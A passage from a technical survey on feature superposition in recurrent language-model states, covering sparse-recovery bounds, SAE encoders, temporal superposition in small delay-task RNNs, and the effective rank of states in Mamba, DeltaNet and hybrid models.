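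Working for every combination of active features is demanding. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead fixes one set of active features and places the directions at random. The errors then have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the total error grows like $\sqrt{s}$ instead of $s$, and a width of order $s \log n$ is enough.

A decoder that searches can recover every combination at about the same width. In 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao analyzed a decoder that searches all the feature values that could have produced an activation and picks the set with the smallest total strength. Garg and colleagues restate this line of work as showing that a width of order $s \log(n/s)$ lets such a decoder recover every combination of $s$ features exactly. The usual condition is *restricted isometry*, which means that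 the map from features to activations nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Suitable random directions satisfy this condition, but a trained model's directions might not.

The table estimates how much room this leaves in practice for a single head's 128-by-128 state, which has $m = 16{,}384$, and for a residual stream with 1,024 dimensions. The estimates assume a million possible features and require the decoder to be accurate to within $\tfrac{1}{2}$, just enough to tell a feature at full strength from an absent one. The proofs by Garg and colleagues and by Vompa give explicit constants. The theorems on sparse optimization give the width only up to a constant. The last row uses a constant of 1, as does the condition in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024); a constant of 2 would roughly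 halve the values in that row.

| Guarantee | Active features, state ($m = 16{,}384$) | Active features, residual stream ($m = 1{,}024$) |
|---|---|---|
| One linear readout, every combination | 8 | 2 |
| One linear readout, a given combination, 99% of the time | 107 | 6 |
| Scale at which proofs based on pairwise overlap stop ($\sqrt{m}$) | 128 | 32 |
| Sparse optimization, every combination (constant assumed to be 1) | about 2,800 | about 110 |

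The two rows for linear readouts give counts at which a proof guarantees success, but decoders can succeed well beyond them. The last row is only a rough scale. The $\sqrt{m}$ row is the limit for a common type of proof that uses only the largest pairwise overlap. When features far outnumber dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so with $\sqrt{m}$ features active the worst-case error $s\mu$ is already as large as the signal. Shi and colleagues note that this limit comes from the proof technique, and that proofs based on restricted isometry can guarantee success with more active features.

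The total number of features has little effect in any of these results. Increasing it from a million to a billion multiplies the width needed for a linear readout of every combination by 1.5, while doubling the number of active features multiplies that width by 4.

### What an SAE encoder can do

Garg and colleagues prove that, for features that are either on or off, the lower bound for linear readouts still holds when a linear map is followed by a bias and a monotonic activation such as ReLU, as in a basic SAE encoder. If the activation is positive exactly when a feature is on, then the dot product fed into it crosses a fixed threshold exactly when the feature is on, so a linear readout could already tell the two cases apart. The theorem doesn't strictly cover TopK SAEs, because their cutoff varies from input to input. Vompa nevertheless puts both types of SAE in the linear regime, because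 neither refines its first estimate.

On average, though, the nonlinearity can help a lot. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, each active with probability $p$. A ReLU decoder fails only when both are active, and it explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains half, whatever $p$ is. The ReLU decoder explains 99% at $p = 0.01$, but at $p = \tfrac{1}{3}$ it does no better than the linear one. So an SAE encoder is comparable to linear readouts in the worst case and does better on average when features are rarely active together, but it loses that advantage when many features are active at once.

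O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder with a single linear map and a nonlinearity falls short of optimal recovery on some inputs, even when optimal recovery is possible. They call this shortfall the *amortisation gap* and measured it on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer matched the true feature values nearly 10% better than an SAE encoder, and optimizing the values separately for each input did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10% on both the feature values and the dictionary. The gap was wider with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active.

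The results on language models are more mixed. On the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues found that short descriptions predicted when an atom fires better for the hidden-layer encoder (median score 0.83) than for the SAE (about 0.6). But iterative sparse coding also scored about 0.6, which they attribute to poor tuning. Vompa replaced activations in Qwen3-4B, a transformer, with reconstructions that used at most 32 atoms. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.100 with a TopK SAE and by 0.041 with *matching pursuit*, which picks one atom at a time and subtracts it before picking the next. Another iterative encoder, run for 16 steps, did worse than TopK, raising the loss by 0.132. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's result to a few very strong features that dominate language-model activations, which suits subtracting them one by one.

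A slower decoder may therefore succeed on a recurrent state where an SAE fails. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which sparse coding algorithms could scale to dictionaries with tens of millions of atoms.

### Why a sum of writes has a high active count

A cached key or value carries one token's features, plus any context that earlier layers have mixed in, while the recurrent state sums many tokens' writes. With a constant forget gate $\alpha$, the weights of those writes add up to $1/(1-\alpha)$, a reasonable measure of the effective memory window. This window is 10 tokens at $\alpha = 0.9$, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

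If each write adds five features that the others lack, the state has roughly 50, 500 or 5,000 active features at these three settings. By the figures above, a linear readout can recover 50 in the typical case. Five hundred is more than overlap-based proofs cover but within the approximate range for sparse optimization, and 5,000 is too many for either. A cached key or value would have about five active features, however long the text.

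The state has more dimensions than the residual stream, which partly offsets the larger number of active features. Under the typical-case guarantee for linear readouts, 16 times the dimensions allow 16 times the active features. If each write carried as many features as a residual-stream vector, a window of 16 tokens would use up that advantage. Under the guarantee for every combination of features, a window of 4 tokens would use it up, and under sparse optimization, a window of about 25.

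Temporal superposition adds to the number of directions. Shi and colleagues write a linear recurrence as a sum over features and ages, so a model that keeps $n$ features for $\tau$ steps must represent $n(\tau+1)$ feature-age pairs. In Mamba-2, age changes only a feature's strength within a head's state. In models with a delta rule or separate fading rates, age can also change the feature's direction, and a dictionary may then need several atoms for one feature. The extra atoms by themselves increase $n$, which has little effect on these bounds.

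The number of active features could be lower than this estimate for several reasons. A feature written many times along the same direction counts only once. A decoder could also ignore old writes because they are weak, but they would still add noise, and Vompa shows that noise and interference use up the same error tolerance. Finally, the layer reads its state with a linear map, $S_t q_t$, so training may discourage states too crowded for linear readout. This pressure is limited because only the reads the model actually makes have to be accurate, whereas an SAE is meant to recover every feature in the state.

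### Learning the dictionary

So far the decoder has known the feature directions. An SAE has to learn them from activations. Does the data even determine them?

According to *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), enough data determines the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its atoms, if no two different sparse combinations of atoms produce the same activation. This surprisingly mild condition also makes the feature values unique when the dictionary is known.

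Without superposition, a high active count doesn't prevent dictionary learning here either. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) considers dictionaries with $r$ atoms, at most $k$ of them active in each sample. If the samples are spread out well enough, on the order of $r^3/(r-k)^2$ of them are enough to determine the dictionary. Even when 90% of the atoms are active in every sample, that is only proportional to $100r$. The difficulty therefore comes from a high active count combined with superposition.

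Even when a unique answer exists, an algorithm may not be able to find it. In *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) gave a polynomial-time method for dictionaries with small pairwise overlaps, guaranteed to work for up to slightly fewer than $\sqrt{m}$ active features. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (2014) explains that methods of that period stopped there because they need two random samples to have only a few active features in common. The spectral method in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (2022) exceeds this limit. In high enough dimensions, it provably works when the number of active features is proportional to $m$, up to logarithmic factors.

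The theory is less encouraging for SAEs trained by gradient descent than for these algorithms. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that features are independent and equally rare. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the result, the SAE with the lowest loss recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse.

Recurrent states also make poor training samples because consecutive states contain almost the same writes, and the early algorithms need samples with little in common. If each state holds the writes from the last 100 tokens, a million tokens of text produce a million states, but only about 10,000 that share no writes. Taking states from far apart in the text reduces the overlap but requires far more text for the same number of samples.

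### What correlated features change

Most of these guarantees either cover every combination or assume that features are independent. In real text, features occur in groups, which can make their values easier to read. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders on records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When they compressed these records into 200 dimensions, words on related topics got similar directions, and interference between them became useful. For example, "December" helps the decoder reconstruct "Christmas" because the two often occur together. If the features vary in only $m$ independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them exactly, however many are active. A state whose active features all come from one topic could therefore be easier to read than the number of active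 features suggests.

However, unusual combinations of features become harder to read. A decoder that relies on "December" to detect "Christmas" may go wrong on a text about Christmas in July, an example Vompa uses. Correlation also makes the dictionary harder to learn. If two features appear together in every sample, nothing in the data separates their directions, and an SAE can save an atom by merging them.

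Summing over tokens makes this problem worse. Prieto and colleagues pooled 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into each record, so words that never shared a sentence could still appear together. A recurrent state pools its window in a similar way. "December" and "Christmas" may arrive in separate writes and then remain in the same state for hundreds of tokens. In an SAE trained on single writes, the two words would be in separate training examples.

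### Decomposing writes instead of states

The strongest reply to the whole argument is that nobody has to learn a dictionary from the sum. A researcher who runs the model has every write, because the forward pass computes $k_t$ and $v_t$. Even from the states and gates alone, the recurrence gives

$$v_t k_t^\top = S_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}$$

Consecutive states are nearly useless as independent samples, but they differ by a single write, which is the part worth studying. The number of features active in that write does not depend on the effective window.

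A dictionary learned on writes also describes the state. If it approximates the write of token $j$ as $\sum_i f_i(j)\, D_i$, where each atom $D_i$ is a matrix, then

$$S_t = \sum_{j \le t} \gamma_{t,j}\, v_j k_j^\top \approx \sum_i \Big( \sum_{j \le t} \gamma_{t,j}\, f_i(j) \Big) D_i$$

where $\gamma_{t,j} = \alpha_{j+1} \cdots \alpha_t$ is the fading that the write has been through. The researcher gets the weight of each atom in the state by adding up known numbers. There may be thousands of active features in the sum, but no decoder has to separate them.

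The delta rule complicates this without ruining it. In Gated DeltaNet the same subtraction gives

$$S_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} = \beta_t\, (v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

which includes whatever the old state returned for the new key. This net change can carry features from many earlier tokens, so a dictionary meant to describe one token should use $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ instead. Later erasures multiply the state from the right, so they alter the key side of an old write and leave its value vector alone. The forward pass supplies everything needed to track these changes.

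Treating a write to the recurrent state as one large matrix can still increase the number of active dictionary atoms. If the value is a sum of five feature directions and the key is a sum of another five, a dictionary with one atom per key-value pair needs 25 active atoms to represent their outer product. Separate dictionaries for keys and values need ten in total, and the same code would run on a transformer's cache.

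The reply doesn't address what happens to the writes. A researcher working with writes knows the full history, but the model at time $t$ has only $S_t$, and different histories can leave the same state. For example, suppose that nothing fades, and a layer writes $v$ under some key and later writes $-v$ under the same key. The list of writes then has two entries, but together they contribute nothing to the state. In less extreme cases, interference blurs the state's record of the writes.

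Reading raises a similar problem. With plain gated addition, a researcher can compute exactly what write $j$ contributes to the layer's output at time $t$, which is $\gamma_{t,j}\,(k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j$. But the contributions of other writes may be much larger, or later layers may not use this one. A dictionary of writes can describe everything that went into the memory, but to find out which features remain usable and which of those the model later reads, a researcher has to measure the state itself and how the model uses it.

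## Small recurrent networks trained to remember

A researcher can draw every feature stored in a two-neuron network as an arrow on a page. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained many thousands of these networks on a pure memory task and examined how the arrows changed as the networks had to remember for longer. This is the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of whether memory makes a network crowd its features together or drop some. The term *temporal superposition* comes from this work.

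### The delay task

At each step the network receives a number $x_t$ and has to output the number it received $\tau$ steps earlier. With $\tau = 2$, the inputs 0.3, 0, 0.8, 0, 0 should produce the outputs 0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0.8. Each input is nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the others. At $\tau = 0$ the network copies its current input, which is the task Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition without memory.

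In the simplest version, the state and the output are

$$h_t = W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_t = w_y \cdot h_t$$

Every step multiplies the old state by $W_h$, so an input that arrived $a$ steps ago lies in the state along the direction

$$w_a = W_h^a W_x$$

The network therefore represents an input along a different direction at each time step after it arrives. The input enters along $w_0$, moves to $w_1$, and is due for output when it reaches $w_\tau$. The network needs $\tau + 1$ directions, one for the input due now and $\tau$ for the inputs still waiting. Two neurons allow only two orthogonal directions, so some must overlap when $\tau \geq 2$. Because there is only one input feature, all of this overlap is between inputs from different time steps.

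Sharma and colleagues trained three versions. The first is the linear network above. The second adds a ReLU to the output, and they call it an "SSM", although it is much simpler than Mamba. The third also applies a ReLU to the old state before multiplying it by $W_h$.

### Two kinds of interference

If $\tau = 2$ and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees without shrinking it, an input enters along $w_0 = (1, 0)$, turns to $w_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ after one step and reaches $w_2 = (0, 1)$ after two, when it is due to be output. The readout $w_y$ is also $(0, 1)$, so an input of 1 from two steps ago correctly produces an output of 1. But an input of 1 from one step ago produces 0.71 when the correct output is 0. Sharma and colleagues call this *projection interference*, because the readout responds to an input of the wrong age.

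*Composition interference* requires two inputs. If one input of 1 has just arrived and another arrived two steps ago, the state is $(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)$. A single input of 1.41 from one step ago would produce the same state, so no decoder can distinguish the two histories. At the next step the network outputs 1.41, but the correct output is 0.

Both kinds appear in the formula for the loss. Write $r_a = w_y \cdot w_a$ for how strongly the readout responds to an input of age $a$. For the linear network, the expected squared error at a step after the first $\tau$ is

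$$\underbrace{p\nu\,(r_\tau - 1)^2}_{\text{task}} \;-\; \underbrace{2p^2\mu^2 \sum_{a \ne \tau} r_a}_{\text{mean correction}} \;+\; \underbrace{p\nu \sum_{a \ne \tau} r_a^2}_{\text{projection interference}} \;+\; \underbrace{p^2\mu^2 \sum_{a \ne a'} r_a r_{a'}}_{\text{composition interference}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the nonzero inputs and $\nu$ is the mean of their squares. The task term is zero when the due input comes out at full strength. The mean correction exists because the network has no constant term: if the inputs average above zero, a little projection interference can stand in for the missing constant. The composition term multiplies readouts from different ages, so it falls when they have opposite signs, which pushes directions to opposite sides of the readout.

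The composition term contains $p^2$ because two inputs have to be nonzero together, so only projection interference matters when inputs are rare enough. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coefficient on projection interference is 13 times the coefficient on composition interference at $p = 0.1$, and 133 times at $p = 0.01$.

In the 45-degree example, the rotation also comes full circle after eight steps, so the network wrongly outputs the same input again at age 10. To prevent this, the state has to shrink as well as rotate. Sharma and colleagues prove that without shrinking, the error on an endless sequence grows without limit, except for weights balanced so exactly that training would never find them. The linear networks learned to do both, so the arrows spiral into the origin. In one network trained on a delay of 3, the eigenvalues of $W_h$ partway through training correspond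 to rotating the state by about 29 degrees and shrinking it to 77% at each step.

### Half of the plane is free

A ReLU on the output turns negative readouts into zero. If inputs are so rare that the state almost never holds two of them, the error becomes

$$p\nu \Big[ (\mathrm{ReLU}(r_\tau) - 1)^2 + \sum_{a \ne \tau} \mathrm{ReLU}(r_a)^2 \Big]$$

An input waiting to be read out now causes no interference as long as its direction points away from the readout. Such directions make up half of the plane, and the network performs best when it keeps its waiting inputs there.

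Trained networks came close to this. With a delay of 3 and 99% of inputs zero, the best network rotated the state by 90 degrees at each step and shrank it to 43% of its previous size. A new input therefore enters at right angles to the readout, points directly away from it after one step, is at right angles on the other side after two, and lines up with it after three, when it is due. The input lines up again four steps later, but by then it has faded to $0.43^4$, or about 3%, of its strength when due.

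This arrangement fails when inputs overlap in time. In that network, an input of age 1 points away from the readout and has shrunk less than the input due for output. If the due input contributes $+1$ to the readout, an equally large input of age 1 contributes $-5.4$, so the ReLU outputs zero. When inputs are common, the linear solution works better, turning each input through only about 90 degrees before output. In a sweep over 200 levels of sparsity at a delay of 7, the best networks switched sharply from a total turn of about 90 degrees to about 270 as inputs became sparser.

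The active count seems to explain when the switch happens. The expected number of nonzero inputs among the $\tau + 1$ that matter is $(\tau + 1)p$. Here are some of the best networks that Sharma and colleagues report, ordered by that number:

| Delay $\tau$ | Share of inputs that are nonzero | Expected active count | Total turn before output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.0 | 79° |
| 7 | 30% | 2.4 | 107° |
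| 5 | 30% | 1.8 | 797° |
| 3 | 30% | 1.2 | 269° |
| 2 | 30% | 0.9 | 274° |
| 7 | 10% | 0.8 | 265° |

The change comes somewhere between one and two active inputs, where the odd value of 797 degrees (more than two full turns) also falls. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025), an earlier thesis on the same experiments, describes an unstable range between the two solutions, where the angle jumps around as sparsity changes. These are single selected networks with two neurons, so the threshold probably doesn't carry over to larger states. But the result suggests that the number of active inputs can change how a network stores things as well as how hard they are to read.

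The third version of the network, with a ReLU inside the recurrence, can also forget an input completely. In a linear recurrence with a fixed $W_h$, an old input keeps shrinking but never quite disappears. With the ReLU, an input that makes both entries of the state negative is gone at the next step, because the ReLU sets both to zero. The output is computed from the state before that happens, so a network can move an input into the negative quadrant when it is due, output it and then lose it. The best of these networks did this at high sparsity, with every waiting input in the free half of the plane. Sharma found the sharp cutoff only at short delays, and thinks two neurons are too few to produce it at longer ones.

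Most of the drawings show the best of 100 trained networks. Sharma and colleagues found the expected geometries in 8% to 54% of networks, depending on the version, delay and sparsity. Gradient descent often gets stuck in two dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues also had to pick the best of several runs.

### Five features in two dimensions

The experiment that bears most directly on crowding gives the network five input features, A to E, at each step and trains it to return all five after the delay. The loss gives slightly less weight to each successive feature, from 1 for A and 0.97 for B to about 0.89 for E. Each feature is zero 99% of the time. The state still has two dimensions, and both the recurrence and the output have ReLUs.

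At a delay of 0 the best network arranged the five features as a pentagon, the familiar solution from static toy models. As the delay grew, it kept fewer features:

| Delay $\tau$ | Feature-age pairs the task asks for | Features kept | Directions in use | Directions per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | A, B, C | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | A, B | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | A | 4 | 2 |
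| 5 | 30 | A | 6 | 3 |

The network either keeps a feature for the whole delay or ignores it from the start, a strategy Sharma and colleagues call "all-or-none". Storing a feature helps only if the network outputs it at the right time, so storing it for four steps out of five would cause interference with no benefit.

In this experiment, longer memory changed what the network kept, but there is no sign that it changed how tightly the network packed it. The task required six times as many directions at a delay of 5 as at a delay of 0, but the network used 6 instead of 5. The all-or-none rule also limits the total to multiples of $\tau + 1$, so at a delay of 3, a network that represents more than 4 directions must represent at least 8. A state with room for six or seven directions at every delay would produce every row of the table.

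The result depends on the state already being full at a delay of 0, when five features share two dimensions. With a single input feature, the same network would need one direction at a delay of 0 and six at a delay of 5, raising the load from 0.5 to 3. Memory can therefore create superposition in a state that would otherwise have spare dimensions. The network drops features in response to further demand only once the state is full.

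Whether the network shows superposition also depends on how one counts features. If "A" is one feature regardless of its age, the network at a delay of 5 stores one feature in two dimensions, which is not superposition in the usual sense. But an SAE trained on its states would find up to six directions, each representing "A" at a different number of steps ago.

Sharma's thesis gives a reason to expect temporal superposition to be milder than static superposition. In a static toy model, every feature has its own readout, so each feature can interfere with its neighbours. In the delay task, most stored directions hold values that aren't due for output yet, and no readout points along them. Sharma therefore suggests that storing an extra age may cause less interference than storing an extra feature. The five-feature runs can't confirm this because their totals change in steps that are too coarse.

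### Larger states

The same pattern appears with ten input features and a delay of 2, where the task requires 30 feature-age pairs. A two-dimensional state kept two features. A five-dimensional state kept many more, with some interference. A ten-dimensional state kept all ten and had almost no projection interference, because nearly all the waiting directions had negative readouts.

The smallest and largest of these states both hold three directions per dimension, 6 in two dimensions and 30 in ten. The larger state may have had room for more, since the task had only ten features. But a load of 3 evidently did little damage in the larger state, at least with sparse inputs and the decoder the network was trained with.

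Sharma and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with 100 dimensions on 75 features, again with a delay of 2. In all of them, the waiting directions had negative readouts on average, so the free half-space also appears in higher dimensions. These runs are less informative about capacity. Returning all 75 features at full strength would give the due directions an average readout of 1, but the highest averages plotted are around 0.06. Some networks had negative averages, probably because a ReLU that outputs zero passes no training signal back. With a leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through, every network had a positive average.

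Small recurrent networks can also fail at memory tasks when their states are far from full. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), small recurrent cells stored 32 key-value pairs with at least 99% accuracy, but with only four pairs and some distracting tokens in between, accuracy fell to about 2%. Accuracy was just as low at 64 tokens as at 256, so gradual forgetting doesn't explain the failure. According to the paper, the cells never learned which tokens to write because the loss scored only one token at the end of each sequence. Language models constantly have to make this selection, but a network in the delay task doesn't, because every nonzero input matters.

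### When age changes only a feature's strength

Training on a fixed delay is unusual, because a model reading text doesn't know when it will need a name again. In a variant of the task, Sharma and colleagues drew the delay at random between 0 and 10 and gave the network a cue to start reproducing the sequence. Many of the best networks then kept each feature on a single line through the origin, where it shrank as it aged, instead of using a spiral. In the plots, up to seven features share two or three principal directions, and the static pentagon reappeared in some of the sparse networks with a linear recurrence.

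Sharma and colleagues call these results preliminary, and two neurons can't solve this version of the task perfectly. Still, the results suggest that the arrangement of one direction per age comes partly from the fixed delay.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units, an older type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens from an alphabet of 30. Networks with 512 or more dimensions gave each position its own subspace. Networks with 48 or 64 dimensions used the same direction for a token at every position and marked the position by the magnitude along that direction. By the paper's count, this takes 30 directions, while a separate direction for each token at each position would take about 300.

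To check this, Csordás and colleagues edited the final state to encode a different token at one position, then had the network decode the sequence. In the 64-dimensional networks, edits that assumed different magnitudes worked 87% of the time, while edits that assumed separate subspaces almost never worked. Here the small state led the network to reuse directions, the opposite of what the simple argument about temporal superposition predicts.

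An SAE would probably struggle to read such a state, even though the dictionary it needs has only 30 atoms. The network decodes the strongest token, subtracts it and moves on to the next, but an SAE encoder reads everything in a single pass. Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer failed to read the whole sequence at once. Csordás and colleagues note that the network's scheme suits reading a sequence back in order and can't serve as a general memory.

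### What carries over to Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet

In the delay networks, $W_h$ is a full matrix, and training can make it rotate the state. A Mamba-2 head can't rotate its state because its scalar decay preserves the state's direction (Liang and Song, 2026, *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*). It therefore needs $n$ directions, not $n(\tau + 1)$, to hold $n$ features for $\tau$ steps.

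A Mamba-2 head also can't solve the delay task the way these networks do. If it wrote every input under the same key and read with the same query, the newest input would always come out strongest. It would need earlier layers to supply keys that depend on a token's position, so that the same feature would enter the state along different directions at different positions and stay in those directions. The state could still become crowded this way, but only if the model learns to use such keys.

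Even in Mamba-2, a stored feature's direction across several heads can change with age. If two heads store the same feature equally strongly, one with a forget gate of 0.9 and the other with 0.99, then after 20 tokens the first copy has 12% of its original strength and the second has 82%. This turns their joint direction by about 36 degrees. In the original Mamba, the same effect occurs within a single layer's state because it has separate fading rates.

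In Gated DeltaNet, each erasure also turns the key side of any older write whose key overlaps with the new one. If the two keys overlap by 0.3 and the erasure is at full strength, the old key turns by about 17 degrees. For random keys in 128 dimensions, one erasure turns it by about 5 degrees and a hundred turn it by nearly 50. The direction of the turn depends on which tokens came afterwards, so two writes of the same age can end up pointing in different directions. A dictionary with one atom per age wouldn't capture this. Kimi Delta Attention also fades each key channel separately, as *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) explains, so an old write can turn even when no later key overlaps with it.

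Mamba-3 has the mechanism most similar to the spiral. It rotates pairs of state coordinates by an angle that depends on the current token. When Liang and Song removed the rotation from trained Mamba-3 models, new writes lined up more with what the state already held, and the state grew larger. Rotation therefore seems to spread writes out, much as it does in the two-neuron networks. But *Mamba-3* (2026) also proves that the same layer can be written with plain scalar decay if the rotation is moved into the write and read vectors. In that form, a stored write keeps its direction, but the same feature is written along a different direction each time. Whether age creates new directions in Mamba-3 therefore depends on the coordinates a researcher chooses, although the feature takes up many directions in both forms.

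The free half-space is less likely to carry over to a language model's recurrent layer, because it depends on each feature having one fixed readout followed directly by a ReLU. In the language model's layer, the readout $S_t q_t$ is linear and the query changes from token to token, so a direction that doesn't interfere with one query's readout may interfere with the next one's. Forgetting may be easier than in the linear delay networks, since the delta rule allows sharp forgetting without a ReLU.

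### Does recurrence make superposition worse?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that language models already show superposition and that recurrence and memory will "exacerbate" it. Their single-feature networks support this, since a feature that would need one direction without memory needs several with it. If "exacerbate" means more directions per dimension, however, their five-feature networks don't support it, because longer delays led those networks to lose features.

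Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is far from a language model. The networks are small, the inputs are independent, and the task is only to copy an input. They also say that sparsity over time may be a strong assumption, which is probably the biggest problem for this question. In the five-feature runs with a delay of 5, the 30 relevant feature-age pairs contain an average of 0.3 nonzero values. A language model's recurrent state may hold hundreds of active features when the forget gate is slow. The small networks lost the sparse arrangement when inputs overlapped this much, although larger states may tolerate more overlap before losing it. Shi and colleagues also leave open how common and stable these geometries are in wider networks.

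The study trained no attention model either, so it can't show that recurrent states are more crowded than caches. As a rough guess for the five-feature task, a cache with two-dimensional values could store the same pentagon at every step, and a head that attends exactly $\tau$ entries back would return all five features at any delay. The cache would use five directions in each two-dimensional entry, compared with four to six in the recurrent state. The two memories would then be about equally crowded, but at delays of 3 or more the recurrent state would return only one of the five features.

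## How much of their state trained language models use

Researchers know how many features a network should store in a toy task they designed, but not in a language model, so for language models they have measured how many directions the trained state fills. They have found that it fills few of those available. For example, in a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, Nazari and Rusch found that the average head, whose state is 128 by 128, has an effective rank of about 7. This number is hard to interpret, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the state has plenty of room left.

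### Measuring how full a state is

Any state matrix splits into components, each the product of one direction on the value side and one on the key side. The strengths of the components are the matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, often called the state's *energy*. The *effective rank* compares this total with the strongest component:

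$$\mathrm{er}(S) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A 4-by-4 state with singular values 10, 5, 5 and 0 has an effective rank of $(100 + 25 + 25)/100 = 1.5$. If all four singular values were equal, the effective rank would be 4. *Rank utilisation* is the effective rank divided by the smaller of $d_k$ and $d_v$. It is 0.375 in this example and at most 1 for any state.

Even a state full of random content would only reach a utilisation of about 0.25, so 1 isn't a realistic standard. This is because the largest singular value of a large square matrix of independent random numbers is about twice the root-mean-square one. For a 128-by-128 state, a utilisation of 0.25 is an effective rank of 32.

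Other papers count differently. *SPARE* counts the components needed to reach 95% of the energy. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, count every component more than one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest. Here are three invented 128-by-128 states that have nearly the same effective rank:

| Singular values | Effective rank | Components holding 95% of the energy | Components above 1/10,000 of the strongest |
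|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal, the rest zero | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each 70% of the one before | 2.0 | 5 | 26 |
| One of 10, and 127 of 1 | 2.3 | 117 | 128 |

The last state has a nonzero component in every direction, and its 127 weak components together hold more energy than the strong one, but its effective rank barely reflects this.

### A few strong directions, whatever the text

The 370-million-parameter DeltaNet has a mean utilisation of 0.053, about a fifth of the random benchmark. Utilisation in individual heads ranges from 0.01 to 0.16, which corresponds to effective ranks of about 1 to 20.

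The same pattern appears in large *hybrid* models, which mix recurrent layers with some attention layers. *SinkState* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them (Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Kimi-Linear-48B) on 32 book passages of 64,000 tokens each. Between 2 and 15 components, out of up to 128, held 99% of the state's energy. Keeping 2 to 16 components was enough to recover 99% of the layers' output.

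These strong directions depend little on the text's meaning. On books, a single direction captured 39–74% of the energy of a head's queries, keys or values in most cases, and on meaningless sequences of random tokens it captured 72–90%. The directions also change little over a passage. The eight strongest from the first thousand tokens still accounted for 71–88% of the energy at the end.

This changes what a low effective rank implies. Suppose that all keys share a common part $c$ and all values share a common part $m$, so that $k_t = c + \tilde k_t$ and $v_t = m + \tilde v_t$, where the remainders average to zero. With plain addition and no decay, the state is

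$$S_t = t\, m c^\top + \sum_{j \le t} \tilde v_j \tilde k_j^\top + \text{cross terms}$$

Copies of the shared part add up in the same direction, so its energy grows with $t^2$, while the energy of the distinct parts grows only with $t$. If the shared part makes up a tenth of the energy of each key and value, it accounts for about 91% of the state's energy after 1,000 tokens. The state's effective rank is then about 1.1, although it also contains the distinct parts of 1,000 writes. Forgetting and the delta rule both slow this build-up.

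The 99% figure for the output has the same weakness. Queries also concentrate in a few directions, so much of what a layer reads out may be an offset that hardly varies from text to text. Such an offset can make up most of the output's energy while giving later layers no information about the text.

Using a looser count, Sun and colleagues found that about half of the recurrent heads in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter hybrid, reach nearly 128 components, while the other half stay low. Each group contains the same heads for prose, code and mathematics. This is compatible with the spectra that Jiang and colleagues found in a related model, because a component at Sun and colleagues' threshold has only one hundred-millionth of the energy of the strongest. A head can therefore have all 128 components above the threshold and still have 99% of its energy in a handful of them.

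### How long writes survive

The capacity argument also holds only if forget gates are close enough to 1 for the state to retain many writes at once. In *DASC*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the weights of three hybrid models to estimate how fast the state fades, per head in Qwen3-Next and per key channel in the two Kimi models. The last two columns follow from the median decay factor.

| Model | Median decay factor per token | Half of a write is gone after | Effective window, $1/(1-\alpha)$ |
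|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.471 | 0.9 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.942 | 12 tokens | 17 tokens |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.969 | 22 tokens | 32 tokens |

The median channel in Kimi-Linear therefore holds little besides the last two tokens. At five new features per write, the median head in Qwen3-Next would have about 160 features active at once, far fewer than the thousands that a gate of 0.999 would allow. A minority of heads and channels lose information much more slowly, so any crowding of features over long stretches of text would have to occur in those.

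These estimates assume a fixed gate input, but real gates depend on the token, so the actual windows could be longer or shorter. The estimates still rank heads and channels in much the same order as decay on real text does (median correlations of 0.80 to 0.90).

### Cutting the state down

If the weak components hold nothing useful, a model should work just as well without them. Nazari and Rusch tested this by deleting key channels and the matching query channels, which removes columns from each state. They chose channels in several ways, including one method that estimates from gradients how much each channel affects the loss and another that uses a rank-revealing matrix factorisation to keep a set of channels that overlap as little as possible. After pruning, they briefly fine-tuned most of the models on web text.

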